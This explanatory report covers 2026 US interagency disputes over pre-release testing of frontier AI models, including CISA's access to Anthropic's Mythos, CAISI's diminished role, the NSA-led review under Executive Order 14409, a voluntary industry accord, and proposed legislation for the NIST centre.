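In 2026, Trump's officials fought over which agencies would get to examine new AI models before release. That choice partly determines how early CISA can warn operators about a model. In June, Trump let the NSA decide which models need a classified review, and made the Treasury and CISA its partners in designing the process. CAISI, which held the government's testing agreements with developers, got only a consulting role.

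### CISA's late access to Mythos

The dispute intensified in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release and gave it to about 40 organisations, which mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

CISA did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the NSA was using it even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios reported in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that it could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos.

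Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, but a briefing is a poor substitute for running the model on the software that hospitals and power companies use.

By then, CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million, and it had only an acting director, Nick Andersen. Axios said it was unclear whether these problems had played any role in CISA's lack of access. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Treasury were still negotiating access for civilian agencies more broadly.

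CISA got the model about two months after the announcement. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that access was "imminent" and that officials might have CISA coordinate Mythos scans across federal agencies. On 17 June, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency had received full access about a week earlier. Cairncross's office had not yet set clear rules for using the model.

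By 6 July, a CISA team was using Mythos to search government code for bugs, Satter reported for Reuters. Two sources said the team had already found a large number, though Reuters could not establish how serious they were. So CISA still had people who could use the model, but the reported work did not extend to private operators.

In late June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5, the successor model.

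### How CAISI lost ground

CAISI had early access to Mythos, but it was losing influence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

In May, CAISI announced its three new testing agreements, then deleted the announcement a few days later. According to CNN's sources in Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'*, the White House requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that nobody told CAISI's staff the reason. Both accounts could be true if only the centre's managers were told. Testing continued after the deletion, according to two of Transformer's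 sources.

People involved in the struggle behind this described it to the Washington Post as a "knife fight" (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). Cairncross proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials wanted testing to stay in a civilian agency. Other aides thought almost any regulation would slow American companies down.

Those aides won a delay on 21 May, when Trump cancelled the order's signing at the last minute. The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web. It would also have given the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave CAISI no mandate.

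That month, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CNN reported that officials told the centre to stop communicating with the public and barred it from meetings with other agencies.

A bar on meetings would do the most damage to coordination, because CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce. But CNN relied on unnamed sources and did not say how long the bar lasted. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington in mid-June. Transformer reported that administration officials attended Fall's meetings with Anthropic. The bar may therefore have been brief, or applied only to policy meetings.

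Fall's meetings followed the government's most forceful intervention of the year. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic shut Fable down worldwide until about the end of the month. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. Although Commerce had lost much of the argument over testing, it could still use a different bureau to take a model off the market.

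### The case for each agency

The NSA has the classified facilities and cleared staff to test a model against what the agency knows about real attackers. Secrecy is useful because a good test may involve unfixed software flaws. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should obviously take part for these reasons, but should not control the whole process. AI companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality.

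Commerce officials objected for a different reason. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and the officials argued that fewer would do so if the testers worked for intelligence agencies. They also expected other countries to see such testing as a weapon. Several leading developers have continued to work with the government, so the first prediction has not clearly come true, but these developers may have felt they had little choice after the Anthropic shutdown.

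CAISI's supporters cite its technical staff and its existing agreements. CNN found that much of the industry regarded it as the natural point of contact, and some officials said it was the only agency with the right staff. They also worried that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that CAISI was essential for tests that only a government can do properly, such as checking whether a model contains classified information and might leak it.

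Senator Ted Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. In a letter of 26 June, released by his office (2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and publish its research where possible. Budd praised both the NSA's expertise and CAISI's public reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. This is a strong argument for publishing at least some results, because a hospital choosing an AI model cannot consult a classified assessment.

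Administration officials told CNN that it was right for several departments to share oversight of AI because it affects so many industries. This makes sense because no agency has all the necessary expertise, but someone still has to settle disagreements between departments. In June, the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer, while another White House official pushed for terms more favourable to industry.

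### How the review works under Executive Order 14409

Trump set out the new review in section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to design it.

They first develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for deciding which models need special treatment. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. If the NSA director decides that it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".

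The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might use its early access to find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers could use the same model. Trump set no waiting period between the release to partners and the public release.

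The process is voluntary. Section 3 expressly rules out using it as a licensing requirement, so the government cannot use it to block a release. Trump did not say what happens if the testers need more time or disagree with the developer about a risk. The Brennan Center noted that a developer could apparently release the model anyway but might face legal and financial consequences, a threat the June export controls made credible.

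| Task | Who leads | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser and NIST |
| Designate a covered frontier model | NSA director | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser and CISA director; others in the Defense Department as appropriate |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser and NIST |
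| Choose trusted partners | Developers and the federal government | Nobody named |

NIST has a say in how the process works, but Trump did not name it among those the NSA director must consult on designations. The order does not mention the Energy Department, although the three lead agencies can coordinate with others "as appropriate". Energy's absence makes some sense because the review covers only cyber capabilities. But the order sets up no equivalent review for nuclear, chemical or biological risks, so tests for those still depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements and the 2024 agreement between Energy and Commerce.

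The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal for federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to test frontier models, at a cost of roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The proposal's main criticism of the current process is that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

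The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without them, early access could go to large companies that already know the right officials, while small utilities wait. CISA had this problem with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an industry partnership it set up in 2021 without clear rules for joining. CISA's advisory committee later asked the agency to be more open about membership.

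### CISA's rank and its capacity

CISA came out of the dispute with a stronger formal role than NIST. It is one of three agencies leading the design of the review, and its director has a say in every designation.

CISA was poorly equipped for the job. A week before Trump signed the order, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source who described the agency as "at the table, not in the game." Another source said Andersen had joined the White House's early calls about Mythos but had little influence on the response. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Trump's budget proposal would cut as many as 766 more posts, about a quarter of the remaining staff, although Andersen had told employees the agency planned to hire more than 300 people.

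The cuts may not explain everything. Axios noted that some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness at protecting infrastructure even before 2025. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the order came with no new money for any of the agencies.

The NSA has both the formal authority and the expertise, so it probably does most of the technical work. CISA could be most useful in deciding which operators need early access and helping them use it, but to do that it needs to know what the tests found. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention sharing them with infrastructure operators.

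### The unpublished framework

The White House showed companies a draft of the voluntary framework on 4 August, three days after the deadline. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and it was unclear whether the draft was final.

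Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but they apply much less to basic facts such as how a developer enters the process or what happens after 30 days. CNN later reported that even the companies were confused about which models the government would review.

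The government was already reviewing models without a finished framework. It worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. There appears to be no public record of the NSA director designating any model, or of CISA's role in any particular review.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

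On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a further voluntary agreement, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

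These measures make the companies and their auditors responsible for checking safety. They could complement government testing, but ordinary auditors lack the classified knowledge that the NSA or Energy can use. The signatories also differ from CAISI's testing partners. Microsoft had a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed but had not announced agreements with CAISI in May.

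Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

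Clayton's appointment gave the intelligence side some of what it had sought in May. Cairncross had wanted a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and the director now coordinated AI policy more broadly. However, there is no public evidence that the force tests models itself or has replaced the review under the June order.

### The NIST centre's money, staff and legal status

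According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Fall resigned in July from the NIST centre, now called CAISSI, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. There is no clear public sign that the White House has lifted the June restriction on publishing.

Reports of the centre's budget range from $10 million to $15 million a year, mostly because they count different things. Congress provides $10 million. Transformer added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, for a total of about $15 million. CNN reported "less than $15 million". The Associated Press used the lower figure and reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget about eight times as large, while Transformer used the higher figure and reported almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80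 million to $90 million. CNN put the American centre's staff at roughly 30, about a third of the British number.

Members of Congress have proposed giving the centre more money and a basis in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing role into statute, raise its funding to $20 million and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and make the centre a separate part of the Commerce Department, where it would license the private organisations that audit AI models. By July, its sponsors had not introduced the full bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

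Some lawmakers had also discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department because they saw a possible conflict between Commerce's mission to promote economic growth and the centre's concern with safety. Moving it to Energy would bring it closer to supercomputers and nuclear expertise, but any move would take time and might unsettle its small staff. Keeping the centre at Commerce and writing its role into law would be simpler, and would make it harder for a president to abolish. Such a law would not by itself give the centre a say in the NSA's designations or oblige the White House to act on the centre's test results.
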